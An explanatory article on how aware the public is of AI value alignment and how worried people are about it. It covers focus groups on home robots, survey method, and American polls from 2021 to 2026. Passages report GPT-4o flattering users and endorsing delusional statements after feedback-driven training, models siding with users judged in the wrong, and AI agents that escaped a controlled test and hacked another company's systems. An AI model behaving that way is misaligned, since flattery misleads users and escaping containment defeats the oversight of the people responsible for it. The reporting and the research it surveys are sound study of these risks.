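# Public awareness of value alignment, and whether people worry that machines may act against human values

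## What value alignment is, and how awareness and concern are measured

Value alignment is the task of making an AI system behave in line with human values. It is unclear how much the public knows about this task, or whether people worry that machines may act against the values of those who use them or live with them. Focus groups in 2023 suggested that most people had hardly considered the matter, while national polls in 2026 have found large majorities concerned. The results are hard to compare, partly because the researchers used different methods and partly because "aware" and "concerned" each cover several states of mind.

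### Two cases of value mismatch

Suppose a family owns a robot that moves around the house, hears what people say and answers questions. A neighbour drops in and asks where the daughter is, and the robot replies that she has gone to the clinic to collect some test results. The robot worked correctly and its answer was true, but the family wanted to keep this private, and a tactful person would have known that. *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2023) gives discretion towards guests as an example of what a household robot needs. Another of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that goes quiet when its owner makes an important call.

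A simple rule, such as blocking all talk of health, would not fix the robot, because it would also stop the robot from telling a paramedic about the daughter's allergies. What the family counts as private depends on who is asking and why. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for this in its working definition of values as abstract concepts that guide behaviour and whose interpretation depends on context.

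In one real case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and the new version endorsed harmful and delusional statements from users. The company withdrew it four days later, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to the company's training, which partly uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and, for this update, focused too much on short-term feedback. Answers that please people in the moment earn good ratings, so the training pushed the model towards flattery. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

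A family will notice when a robot gives away a secret, but people may like being flattered by a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The study also used posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. It chose posts where the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, and the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. People have little reason to complain about a chatbot that agrees with them, so a count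 of complaints would miss most of the problem.

Both cases are examples of value mismatch, in which a machine's behaviour conflicts with the values of the people it affects. Those people need not own the machine (the friend who never gets an apology doesn't), and the term doesn't imply malice or malfunction. People can disagree about whether a case qualifies. A user who wants only encouragement could say that the flattering chatbot serves their values, and that Cheng and colleagues are applying somebody else's.

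Specialists do not use "value alignment" consistently either. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers from a field where publication began in earnest around 2015. They found broad agreement on the general idea but little on the details. Many definitions were shallow, and some papers offered none. Some researchers mean matching the machine's objective function, the numerical score that it works to increase, to what a person wants. Others mean checking whether the norms that govern a group of machines promote a given value. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as a continuing process between people and machines, in which the conflicting demands of different groups need balancing. A pollster who asks the public about "value alignment" is therefore using a term that experts do not define consistently, and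 a respondent who has never heard it may still understand the example of the indiscreet robot.

### Value-aware systems and the VALAWAI project

Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from VALAWAI, a European research project whose name is short for Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence. In VALAWAI's *Value Awareness*, a value-aware system is one that can capture the relevant human value system, understand it, abide by it, and explain its own behaviour and that of others in terms of it. The project breaks this into four technical capabilities, which are easiest to follow with the family's robot:

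- Value acquisition: the robot learns what this family treats as private, from instructions, from data about how they behave, or from both.
- Value representation and reasoning: it stores those values in a form it can compute with, and can detect that discretion conflicts here with helpfulness to a guest.
- Value alignment: it compares a possible reply with the stored values and works out how far the two agree.
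- Value-based explainability: it can tell the family afterwards which value led it to withhold the answer.

Only the third item is value alignment in the usual sense. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) therefore presents value awareness as a step beyond alignment. A chatbot might decline to gossip because its training data contained many polite refusals. Its behaviour would then accord with the family's values, even though it held no explicit model of them and could not reliably explain itself by them. VALAWAI's researchers call such alignment with curated data insufficient in *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results. Their programme starts from this premise, but many engineers work without it. OpenAI's remedies for flattery, for example, were revised training, new system prompts (standing instructions to the model),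 extra guardrails and more testing before release.

The project aimed to build a toolbox that developers could use to add value awareness to their own products. The European Union contributed about €3.9 million, and the Spanish National Research Council coordinated the work. Partners included Sony and Ghent University, where Abbo and Belpaeme are based. CORDIS's *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions* lists three areas of application: social media, where the researchers wanted to counter disinformation and polarisation; social robots, which might manipulate or deceive the people they live with; and medical protocols. It also calls for a component that performs the same function as human moral consciousness, a more ambitious standard than the definition above. The project left regulation to others and the choice of values to people. According to VALAWAI, a machine may adopt and apply a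 value system but may not decide on one.

VALAWAI paid for the 2023 focus groups. Its researchers were curious about public opinion because people tend to explain a robot's actions by beliefs and intentions, which philosophers call taking the intentional stance. Abbo and Belpaeme point out that people do this more or less automatically and then assume that the robot has values, even when nobody has programmed any. Someone who assumes that a robot's values rule out gossiping, for example, has no reason to worry that it will gossip.

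### Hearing, understanding, worrying and ranking

Public awareness and concern involve at least four things: whether a person has heard of the problem, understands it, is concerned about it, and ranks it as important compared with other matters. Pollsters usually call the last of these salience. Reports on public opinion often use "awareness" and "concern" as if each were a single quantity. Elena, an invented respondent, shows how much the four can differ. She is a 58-year-old bookkeeper who has a voice assistant in her kitchen.

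| What the researcher wants to know | A question that gets at it | Elena's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has she heard of it? | "How much have you heard about AI value alignment?" | "Nothing at all" |
| Does she understand it? | "Could a home assistant do something its owner would think wrong, even if it was working properly? How?" | "It could tell my brother about my debts. It doesn't know that's private." |
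| Is she concerned? | "How concerned are you that AI may act against people's values?" | "Very concerned" |
| Is it important to her? | "Which issues matter most to you when you vote?" | Rent, hospitals, pensions |

A newspaper could describe Elena as ignorant, well informed, alarmed or indifferent, and cite one of her real answers each time. A computer science student might give the opposite answers to the first and third questions, having heard a lot about value alignment without worrying about it.

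The kind of awareness most relevant to whether people demand better products or rules is knowing that value mismatch is possible and that preventing it takes work. Elena knows this, though she doesn't know the technical term. A survey that asked her only the first question would measure her vocabulary and wrongly classify her as unaware.

### How researchers ask

In a focus group, a moderator has a handful of people discuss a subject or do tasks related to it. The researcher hears their reasons and the words they use. Pollsters often hold focus groups before writing a questionnaire, to learn how people think about an issue. The method cannot show how common a view is, because the participants are few and seldom chosen at random. The moderator and the other participants also influence what each person says.

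Surveys reach more people but let each person say less. A closed question offers fixed answers and so names the risk it is about. An open-ended question lets respondents answer in their own words, which shows what comes to mind unprompted. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* compares the two formats using a question Pew put to voters just after the 2008 American presidential election, about which one issue had mattered most to their vote. When interviewers read out a list of five issues, 58% of respondents picked the economy, compared with 35% who mentioned it when there was no list. Of those who heard the list, 8% named an issue that was not on it, compared with 43% of those who did not hear it.

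A similar and probably bigger gap should appear with AI, since most people have thought far less about machines' values than about the economy. Asking "How concerned are you that AI may act against human values?" introduces a thought that respondents may never have had. Some will then make up an answer on the spot, which political scientists call a non-attitude. Agree-or-disagree statements carry a further risk, because less informed people are more inclined to agree with any statement a pollster reads to them.

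Open-ended questions err in the other direction. Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* (2023) explains that many people skip them and that the answers vary widely in quality. A blank box may come from someone with no worries about AI or from someone who dislikes typing. Similarly, people tend to appear better informed on tests of political knowledge when they can choose from a list than when they must produce the answer themselves. Respondents are also much more likely to mention particular AI risks in an open-ended question if closed questions about those risks come first, which is why Pew Research Center generally places its open-ended questions near the beginning of the questionnaire.

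A survey experiment uses this sensitivity to wording by splitting the sample at random and giving each half a different version of a question. The halves differ only by chance, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording. In January 2003 Pew found 68% of Americans in favour of military action in Iraq. When the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support was 43%. For value alignment, a researcher could have half the sample read about the robot and the neighbour before asking everyone how concerned they are. The difference between the halves would show whether learning of a mismatch raises concern, at least while people are completing the questionnaire.

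### Who answers, and the margin of error

For a probability sample, pollsters select people at random from the population, for instance from a list of home addresses, so that everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of people who chose to join, often in return for small payments. Pollsters adjust these panels to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education, but they cannot adjust for traits they have not measured. This is a problem for surveys about AI, because people who sign up to answer questions online may well be more at ease with technology than their neighbours. Probability samples also have a problem, since many of the people selected refuse to take part.

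The margin of error describes how far a random sample is likely to differ from the whole population through chance alone. At the usual 95% confidence level, the formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. If half of 1,000 respondents say they are concerned, p(1 − p) is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025, whose square root is about 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives about 0.031. The margin is about 3 percentage points either way, so the true share probably lies between 47% and 53%.

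Halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents, and the size of the country makes almost no difference. The margin is much larger for small subgroups. If only 100 of the 1,000 respondents are under 25, the margin for that age group is about 10 points, so a headline about worried young people may have little evidence behind it. Pollsters' adjustments usually widen the margin somewhat further.

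The margin of error doesn't account for bias in who takes part or in how the pollster words the question. An opt-in poll of 100,000 people would have a margin of 0.3 points by the formula, but its result could still be off by 10 points. Results from Pew's two versions of the 2008 election question differed by 23 points, many times the sampling error in an ordinary national poll. When two surveys about AI disagree by that much, it makes sense to compare their wording before concluding that public opinion has changed.

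### Four readings of the evidence

The findings on value alignment can be interpreted in four main ways. Abbo and Belpaeme interpreted their focus groups as showing that people are unconcerned because they do not know that value mismatch is possible. The 2026 polls lend support to a second view, that people are already concerned about value mismatch but describe it in other words, such as privacy, safety or loss of control. Sceptics of those polls accept that the concern is widespread but think it is weak, and that people express it when a pollster asks but seldom act or vote on it. The fourth view is that most people would readily agree that machines should follow human values, and that the real dispute is over whose values machines should follow.

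## The view that people are unaware and therefore unconcerned

This view comes from a pilot study that Abbo and Belpaeme published on 13 March 2023, less than four months after the release of ChatGPT. They concluded that people are "largely unaware and as such unconcerned" about a mismatch between a robot's behaviour and human values. In other words, people have seldom thought about such a mismatch, they don't worry about it, and they don't worry because they are unaware of it. The study's focus groups are weak evidence for all three claims. Later surveys of what people know about AI provide better support for the claim that people are unaware than for the claim that they are unconcerned.

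### The focus groups

Seventeen volunteers from northern Italy took part, ten male and seven female, with an average age just under 22. Abbo and Belpaeme interviewed them beforehand and grouped them by age and education, so that nobody would feel intimidated speaking in front of someone much older or younger. The four groups were five high-school students, all aged 15; three undergraduates aged 20 or 21; five young adults with a background in computer science, aged 25 to 29; and four young adults without one, aged 24 to 26. Each group met separately and did the same four activities, led by a facilitator who took notes.

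The session opened with a five-minute ice-breaker. Participants thought of jobs that a robot or an AI assistant could do at home, wrote them on sticky notes and stuck them on a floor plan. The facilitator did not define a robot or give examples, so the ideas were largely the participants' own. But the facilitator could widen the conversation by asking about parents of small children, older people or people with disabilities. The groups suggested 21 tasks. Cleaning and home automation were the most common, and many participants imagined a butler, cook, personal trainer or hairdresser.

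The facilitator then explained value awareness, using the examples of the discreet robot and the considerate vacuum cleaner, and asked participants to think about how they behave in someone else's home on a first visit and as regular guests. They had ten minutes to design a value-aware robot with pen and paper. The 17 participants produced 12 designs, so most must have worked alone or in pairs. Four robots were barrels on wheels, with drawers for useful items such as a first-aid kit, and four had a human shape but were visibly mechanical. One was a floating bat that hovered out of the way when nobody needed it. Most designs had built-in rules that the robot could never break, such as a ban on harming humans. Two teams proposed teaching the robot values by voice command, and one suggested that it could also infer them from its sensor data.

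Participants next criticised their designs. The facilitator asked how discretion, privacy, trust, physical safety and emotions might matter, and showed them pictures of voice assistants, robot vacuum cleaners and the humanoid robot Pepper, along with some exchanges with language models. Participants also had to find a moral problem with another team's robot. They discussed whom a robot should obey when two people give it conflicting orders. Nine of the 12 teams wanted an owner or administrator in charge, and two thought the robot should freeze and refuse to choose. One participant suggested that the robot ask for reasons, so that if one person tells it to clear the table and another objects because he wants a second glass of water, it can decide between them.

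Many teams changed their minds at this stage. One had planned a completely quiet and unobtrusive robot, but decided that bystanders should know it was there. The participants' biggest fear was that a robot would break its rules and hurt someone. Their next biggest fear was loss of privacy, and they repeatedly asked for the robot to do all its computing at home and send nothing to outside services.

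Finally, each participant pretended to own the robot and wrote a tweet reviewing it. Twelve of the 17 reviews were positive. Eight described coming home to a tidy house and a dinner that was ready, three described an enjoyable conversation with the robot, and one said it had protected the home from thieves. Three people were sceptical about the robot's abilities or safety. In the last two reviews, the robot had destroyed an expensive piece of furniture, and the owner had found an android asleep in the bed.

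Abbo and Belpaeme concluded that future users of home robots generally don't consider value awareness. They want researchers to identify the moral problems that robots pose in private homes, and to educate the people who build and buy them. They also warn against focusing too much on spectacular dilemmas, as they think the debate about self-driving cars did.

### Whether the participants were unaware

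The facilitator introduced value awareness straight after the five-minute ice-breaker, so only the ice-breaker could have shown what participants thought of without prompting. Abbo and Belpaeme don't report that anybody mentioned values during it. But the facilitator had asked what robots could do, and a person listing the uses of a car probably won't mention collisions. To measure awareness, the facilitator would have needed to ask what might go wrong with a home robot before explaining anything.

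The study also gives no count of the people who were unaware and no standard for deciding who was, so the word "largely" rests on the researchers' overall impression. That impression has some value because they had detailed notes of what each person contributed, but readers cannot check it.

Once they had heard the explanation, the participants gave a fair description of value mismatch. They agreed that a home robot should know what to keep secret and what it must never do. They also thought it should know how to break news to someone, and when people will disapprove of an action they would accept at another time. The point about secrets may echo the facilitator's example, but the point about breaking news went further than either example.

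Such quick learning is hard to interpret. The participants may have already known most of this from living with other people, and needed only a reason to apply it to robots. In that case they resembled Elena, the bookkeeper with the voice assistant. Or the facilitator may have taught them something new. Asking them a question at the start of the session would have helped to show which explanation was right.

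A more modest conclusion is easier to defend. Participants may have known that a robot could malfunction or turn on them, but may seldom have considered that it could work properly and still do something its owners thought wrong. That would be an important gap, though narrower than being unaware of mismatch altogether. Participants mostly imagined physical harm as the result of something going wrong, such as the robot forgetting its values. But the robot that tells a neighbour about the daughter's visit to the clinic has forgotten nothing and is working properly. The popularity of an administrator fits this pattern too. An administrator settles whose orders count, but nobody gives the robot an order when the neighbour asks where the daughter is.

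The conclusion also covers a narrower subject than readers might assume from the abstract. Abbo and Belpaeme accept that the moral dangers of AI in general have been widely publicised, and call for similar efforts on robots. Citing their study as evidence that the public is unaware of the dangers of chatbots, or of AI as a whole, goes beyond what they claimed.

### Whether they were unconcerned

The participants were concerned about injury and loss of privacy. Abbo and Belpaeme trace most of these concerns to science fiction, such as stories in which a robot becomes a killer. They may be right, but people can still be afraid of something they first saw in a film, and a killer robot is an extreme case of value mismatch. The wish to keep sensor data inside the house probably comes more from experience with ordinary technology companies than from films.

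The 12 positive reviews are poor evidence that participants were unconcerned. They describe a robot that the participants had just designed to respect their values, in most cases with unbreakable rules and somebody in charge. Participants may have praised the robot because they cared a great deal about these safeguards. Reviews of a robot with no value awareness would have been more informative, especially if half the participants had reviewed that robot and half had reviewed the value-aware one.

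Testing the claim that people are unconcerned *because* they are unaware requires a comparison, either between aware and unaware people or between the same people before and after an explanation. The five participants with a background in computer science could have allowed a rough comparison, but the paper doesn't compare their answers with those of the other groups. If anything, the order of events suggests that people can start worrying very quickly. The participants were finding moral problems in one another's robots within minutes of learning about value awareness, although the facilitator had told them to.

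### What a sample of 17 can show

The study's small sample of 17 people is a less serious problem than it sounds. Suppose Abbo and Belpaeme had drawn 17 people at random from the population and asked each of them privately what might go wrong with a home robot, and none had mentioned value mismatch. The usual margin-of-error formula is useless here because with p = 0 it gives a margin of zero, which would wrongly imply that nobody in the country had ever had the thought.

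It is better to work out how common awareness could be without making 17 blanks in a row very unlikely. If a share p of the population would mention mismatch, the chance that one randomly chosen person doesn't is 1 − p, and the chance that 17 people all fail to is (1 − p)^17. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 0.16

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound. If more than 16% of the population were aware of mismatch, a random sample of 17 people would include no one who was aware less than one time in 20. If 30% were aware, that would happen about one time in 430. A random sample of 17 people could therefore have comfortably justified the phrase "largely unaware".

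The participants were not a random sample but volunteers under 30 from one part of one country, and Abbo and Belpaeme chose them partly for what they might contribute to the research. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. Nearly a third of the participants had a background in computer science, which should have made them better informed than most people, but people who volunteer to talk about robots may also like them more than most people do.

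People in a focus group also hear one another, so their answers are not independent. In the extreme case, where each group's answers count as one, the study has four observations instead of 17. The upper bound then rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%, so a majority of people could be aware.

The calculation also assumes that nobody mentioned mismatch, but participants did talk about harm, privacy and tact after the facilitator explained the subject. Repeating the session with another 1,000 Italians would have estimated very precisely what people say after a short lesson on value awareness, but it would not have shown how many had thought about the subject before.

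### How people think a chatbot gets its behaviour

Research on what people know about AI gives the view stronger support. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed findings mostly from North America and Europe and concluded that awareness of AI had been rising steadily but remained uneven. They mean familiarity with AI in general, but a person can use a chatbot every day without suspecting that it might behave in ways nobody intended.

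The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about this in August 2025. Mishra (2026) reanalysed their full published data in *How do people think AI works?*. Most respondents (86%) correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but far fewer knew how chatbots do this.

| Question | Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| How did AI systems learn to write? | They read huge amounts of text (the most accurate answer) | 39% |
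| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What is AI doing when it responds? | Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Guessing which words should come next (the correct answer) | 28% |
| | Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | Passing on an answer that a person in the background writes | 6% |

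On the question about responding, respondents did barely better than the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four answers. They weren't choosing at random, however, because far more of them picked the database than the hidden person. Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% picking the correct answer and 44% picking the database. Experience did seem to help with the question about learning, which frequent users answered correctly more often than non-users.

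These beliefs matter because each wrong answer implies that a person controls what the chatbot writes. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that he was right to cut off his sister over a trivial quarrel. If he thinks programmers wrote its rules, he can conclude that the company wanted it to encourage him, or that a programmer made a mistake in a rule and can correct it. If he thinks it looked the answer up, he can conclude that somebody stored a bad answer. None of these explanations fits GPT-4o, which became more flattering through training, although nobody wrote a rule telling it to flatter people.

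Value alignment looks easy to anyone who believes that a machine does only what its programmers told it to do, since a company would only need to tell the machine to behave well. The belief is reasonable, because it is true of calculators, ticket machines and most of the software that people have used all their lives. Someone who believes this could know that machines sometimes offend or harm people and still see no special problem in preventing it. This is probably the best argument that the public is unaware in the sense that matters, which is not knowing that alignment is difficult.

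The survey may slightly overstate people's ignorance, because some of the wrong answers are partly right. Companies give their chatbots standing instructions, and people write and rate sample answers during training. Many chatbots can also search the web before they reply, so users who have seen this have some reason to say that chatbots look things up. All the questions were also closed, so some respondents will have chosen an answer without holding a real opinion.

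Other research has found similar confusion. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites user studies in which people confused generating text with searching for it, and misunderstood what a chatbot's memory stores and reuses. It also cites focus groups in which laypeople's theories about chatbots influenced how they interacted with chatbots. For CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, researchers interviewed people in the United States and India, many of whom had no clear words for how a chatbot arrives at an answer and resorted to "thinking" and "reading". This language is hard to interpret, because a person who says that a chatbot "thinks" may believe that it has a mind or may have no better verb, and could also be one of the 45% who believe that it consults a database.

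People rate their own knowledge more highly. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, most Americans described their knowledge of AI as basic or working. Younger people, especially younger men, were more likely to claim working or advanced knowledge. This need not contradict the poor results on the knowledge questions, because someone who can get a good recipe from ChatGPT has a working knowledge of it in one ordinary sense.

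Many people think of chatbots when they answer questions about AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten said chatbots, the most common answer. A finding about household robots, which few people have owned, may therefore not reflect what people think of the AI they now use.

### Mistaken ideas can also cause worry

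Some answers in Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) suggest that misunderstanding how AI works can cause worry rather than prevent it. Civiqs, an American polling company, asked people to say in their own words how AI is unsafe, and analysed 4,565 replies. One respondent wrote that AI "is manipulated by the programmers writing the code" and was therefore open to political bias. This respondent is worried because of the common but mistaken belief that programmers determine what AI says, which makes it reasonable to ask who the programmers are and what they want.

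Another respondent had a more accurate picture, pointing out that AI is only as accurate as its training data, that the data come from flawed human beings, and that the models will be biased unless somebody corrects for this. A specialist would explain one kind of value mismatch in much the same way. Civiqs put both replies in the same category, biased programming and output, which was the main worry in 7% of the replies it counted. The 7% therefore includes people with quite different ideas about where the bias comes from.

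The replies can't show how many people are unaware. Civiqs left out respondents who didn't think AI was unsafe and those who were confused or uncertain, and the published categories add up to 100% without them. These are the people Abbo and Belpaeme's conclusion describes. Civiqs also worded the question on the assumption that AI is unsafe in some way. When it separately asked people whether they generally trust AI to be safe, 16% were unsure or had no opinion. That is a sizeable minority, but much smaller than one would expect if most people had never thought about the matter.

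Vocabulary is also a problem in the survey that Mishra reanalysed. Only 51% of respondents knew that AI "hallucination" means making things up. Another 21% thought it meant the AI creating images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant being overwhelmed by too many questions. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know that AI can make things up, but the question also tests whether people know the jargon. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case may not know that engineers call this a hallucination, and false or inaccurate output was the most common worry in the replies to Civiqs. Non-users did slightly better on the question than users, by 52% to 49%, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

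Dreksler and colleagues found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it, though they can also be more concerned about certain risks or uses. This is some evidence against the view that people are unconcerned because they are unaware, but it doesn't refute it, because someone can understand AI fairly well in general without having thought about value mismatch.

### Who has heard of "alignment"

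No published survey seems to ask the public whether they know the term "AI alignment" or "value alignment". Such a question may well exist, since Dreksler and colleagues used a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023, and pollsters have asked many more since. Civiqs has a report section headed "AI Alignment", but its questions measure approval of AI, such as whether it is a good thing and whether it is having a positive effect on the world. A person who dislikes AI because data centres use too much water would count as evidence of misalignment, even if they had never considered how a machine treats human values.

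The closest available test used a more familiar term, LLM. On 7 April 2026, YouGov (2026) told 1,000 Americans that tools like ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs, then asked what LLM stands for. 34% correctly chose "large language model", and 48% were not sure. Among people who use AI every day, 41% got it right. The difference by age was much larger, with 60% of Generation Z answering correctly compared with 18% of baby boomers. "Alignment" appears less often in everyday coverage of AI, so fewer people can probably define it, but this is a guess. The word also has ordinary uses, such as wheel alignment, so some people would say they had heard of it when they were thinking of one of those.

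Even AI experts are not always familiar with the alignment problem. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about a list of technical concepts. He found that 33% had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it, while 47% knew it well or fairly well. Among the academics, 30% were unfamiliar with it. By comparison, only 2% of the experts were unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. If a third of the surveyed experts know little more than the problem's name, most of the public probably doesn't know much about it.

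The exact percentage is uncertain. Even a random sample of 111 people would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and this sample was not random. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and about 10% replied. People interested in AI safety may have been more inclined to answer, and he also recruited some safety researchers through a fellowship. Both would make the sample more familiar with alignment than AI experts in general.

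Field's list of concepts included instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. Field found that 63% of the experts had at most heard of the theory, yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. At least some of the experts must therefore have believed roughly what the theory predicts without knowing much about it.

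An earlier survey avoided the problem of vocabulary by explaining the idea first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave AI researchers a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". After reading it, 41% called this a very important problem and another 13% thought it was among the most important in the field. Most also thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents generally didn't consider it more valuable to work on today. Researchers can evidently understand alignment and agree that it matters without giving it priority, so unawareness is unlikely to be the whole explanation for a lack of urgency.

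### Whether learning about alignment makes experts worry

Field's survey is the most direct evidence that unfamiliarity and a lack of concern go together, though only among experts. He asked about scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew the concept at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

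The cause could run the other way, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about ways of controlling it. The safety researchers in the sample, who are both knowledgeable and worried, could also account for some of the pattern. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that the risks are overstated was also fairly weak, at −0.23. Familiarity therefore accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (the square of the correlation).

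Field also ran an experiment, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. He randomly assigned each expert one of four short readings and asked for their opinions before and after. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the magazine article.

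Russell's explanation made no clear difference to these experts' concern, but this is only limited evidence against the view that they were unconcerned because they were unaware. Many of them had already heard of the alignment problem, so they learned less from the reading than a layperson would. The experiment was also too small to detect anything but a large effect, since only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading. A similar experiment with several thousand members of the public, most of whom have presumably never read an explanation of value mismatch, would be a much better test of Abbo and Belpaeme's claim about ordinary users.

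## The view that people are concerned but use other words

On this view, people worry about value mismatch without knowing the term, and talk instead about AI getting out of control or acting on its own. Elena, the bookkeeper, would be typical of them. Pollsters found large majorities with this kind of worry soon after the focus groups. In July 2023, four months after Abbo and Belpaeme's paper appeared, YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 86% of them believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. Such an accident is close to what specialists mean by a severe mismatch, because the machine would be doing something nobody wanted.

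The polls of autumn 2026 measured worry more directly than questions about what *could* happen, which are easy to agree with. They leave little doubt that most Americans are worried about AI. The view that people are concerned but use other words depends on them being worried about the machine's own behaviour, which is less clear.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Americans answered these polls after alarming news about AI. Over the summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher at Anthropic, another leading AI company, publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online in the four days to 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*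 reports that 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society.

Judging by the 69% figure, Americans no longer seem "largely unaware", at least if awareness means having heard that AI may be dangerous. But the figure is little evidence of whether they understand the danger, since someone could follow the news about a slowdown and assume that the companies were worried about unemployment.

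CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will "act on their own to harm people". This is the clearest evidence for the view, because the phrase describes a machine causing harm without a human attacker. But even more people worried that humans would use the models to harm others.

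The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 adults about control of AI between 24 and 28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. Respondents rated each goal separately and did not support them all equally. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that only about half called promoting technological innovation extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said this of competing with China.

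But people can consider human control important without worrying that they will lose it. About as many respondents wanted the government to protect workers, so human control did not stand out as the public's main demand. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, told the reporter that his chief concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, the film "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it.

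For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll asked a national sample of adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those asked, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which add up to the 73% in the headline. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

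The words "could potentially" include unlikely outcomes, so a person who thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction can sensibly be somewhat concerned about it, just as people insure their houses against fire. When pollsters ask whether the danger is large or likely, fewer people agree. An October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos found that 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters think extinction is likely, although very few voters rank AI among their top issues. These results are compatible with the 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned. About a third of Americans seem to take the possibility very seriously, and about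 another third are uneasy about it.

### How general unease has changed since 2021

Pew Research Center has the longest run of comparable answers. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults, has a margin of error of 1.8 points.

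| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise in concern happened between December 2022 and August 2023, and the figure has barely moved since. Pew Research Center notes that its 2021 question included a short definition of AI and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Dropping this wording can't explain the rise, because Pew had already done so by December 2022, when the result was nearly the same as in 2021. Abbo and Belpaeme published their paper in the middle of this period, so part of the difference between their conclusion and the 2026 polls may reflect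 a real change in opinion, if Italians' views moved similarly.

People who choose the middle answer also express some concern. The share of Americans who are at least as concerned as excited was already 82% in 2021, and is now 89%. This probably overstates the worry, because Pew offers no answer for people who feel neither, and someone who never thinks about AI might well choose "equally". The true share of worried people is between the 52% who lean towards concern and the 89%.

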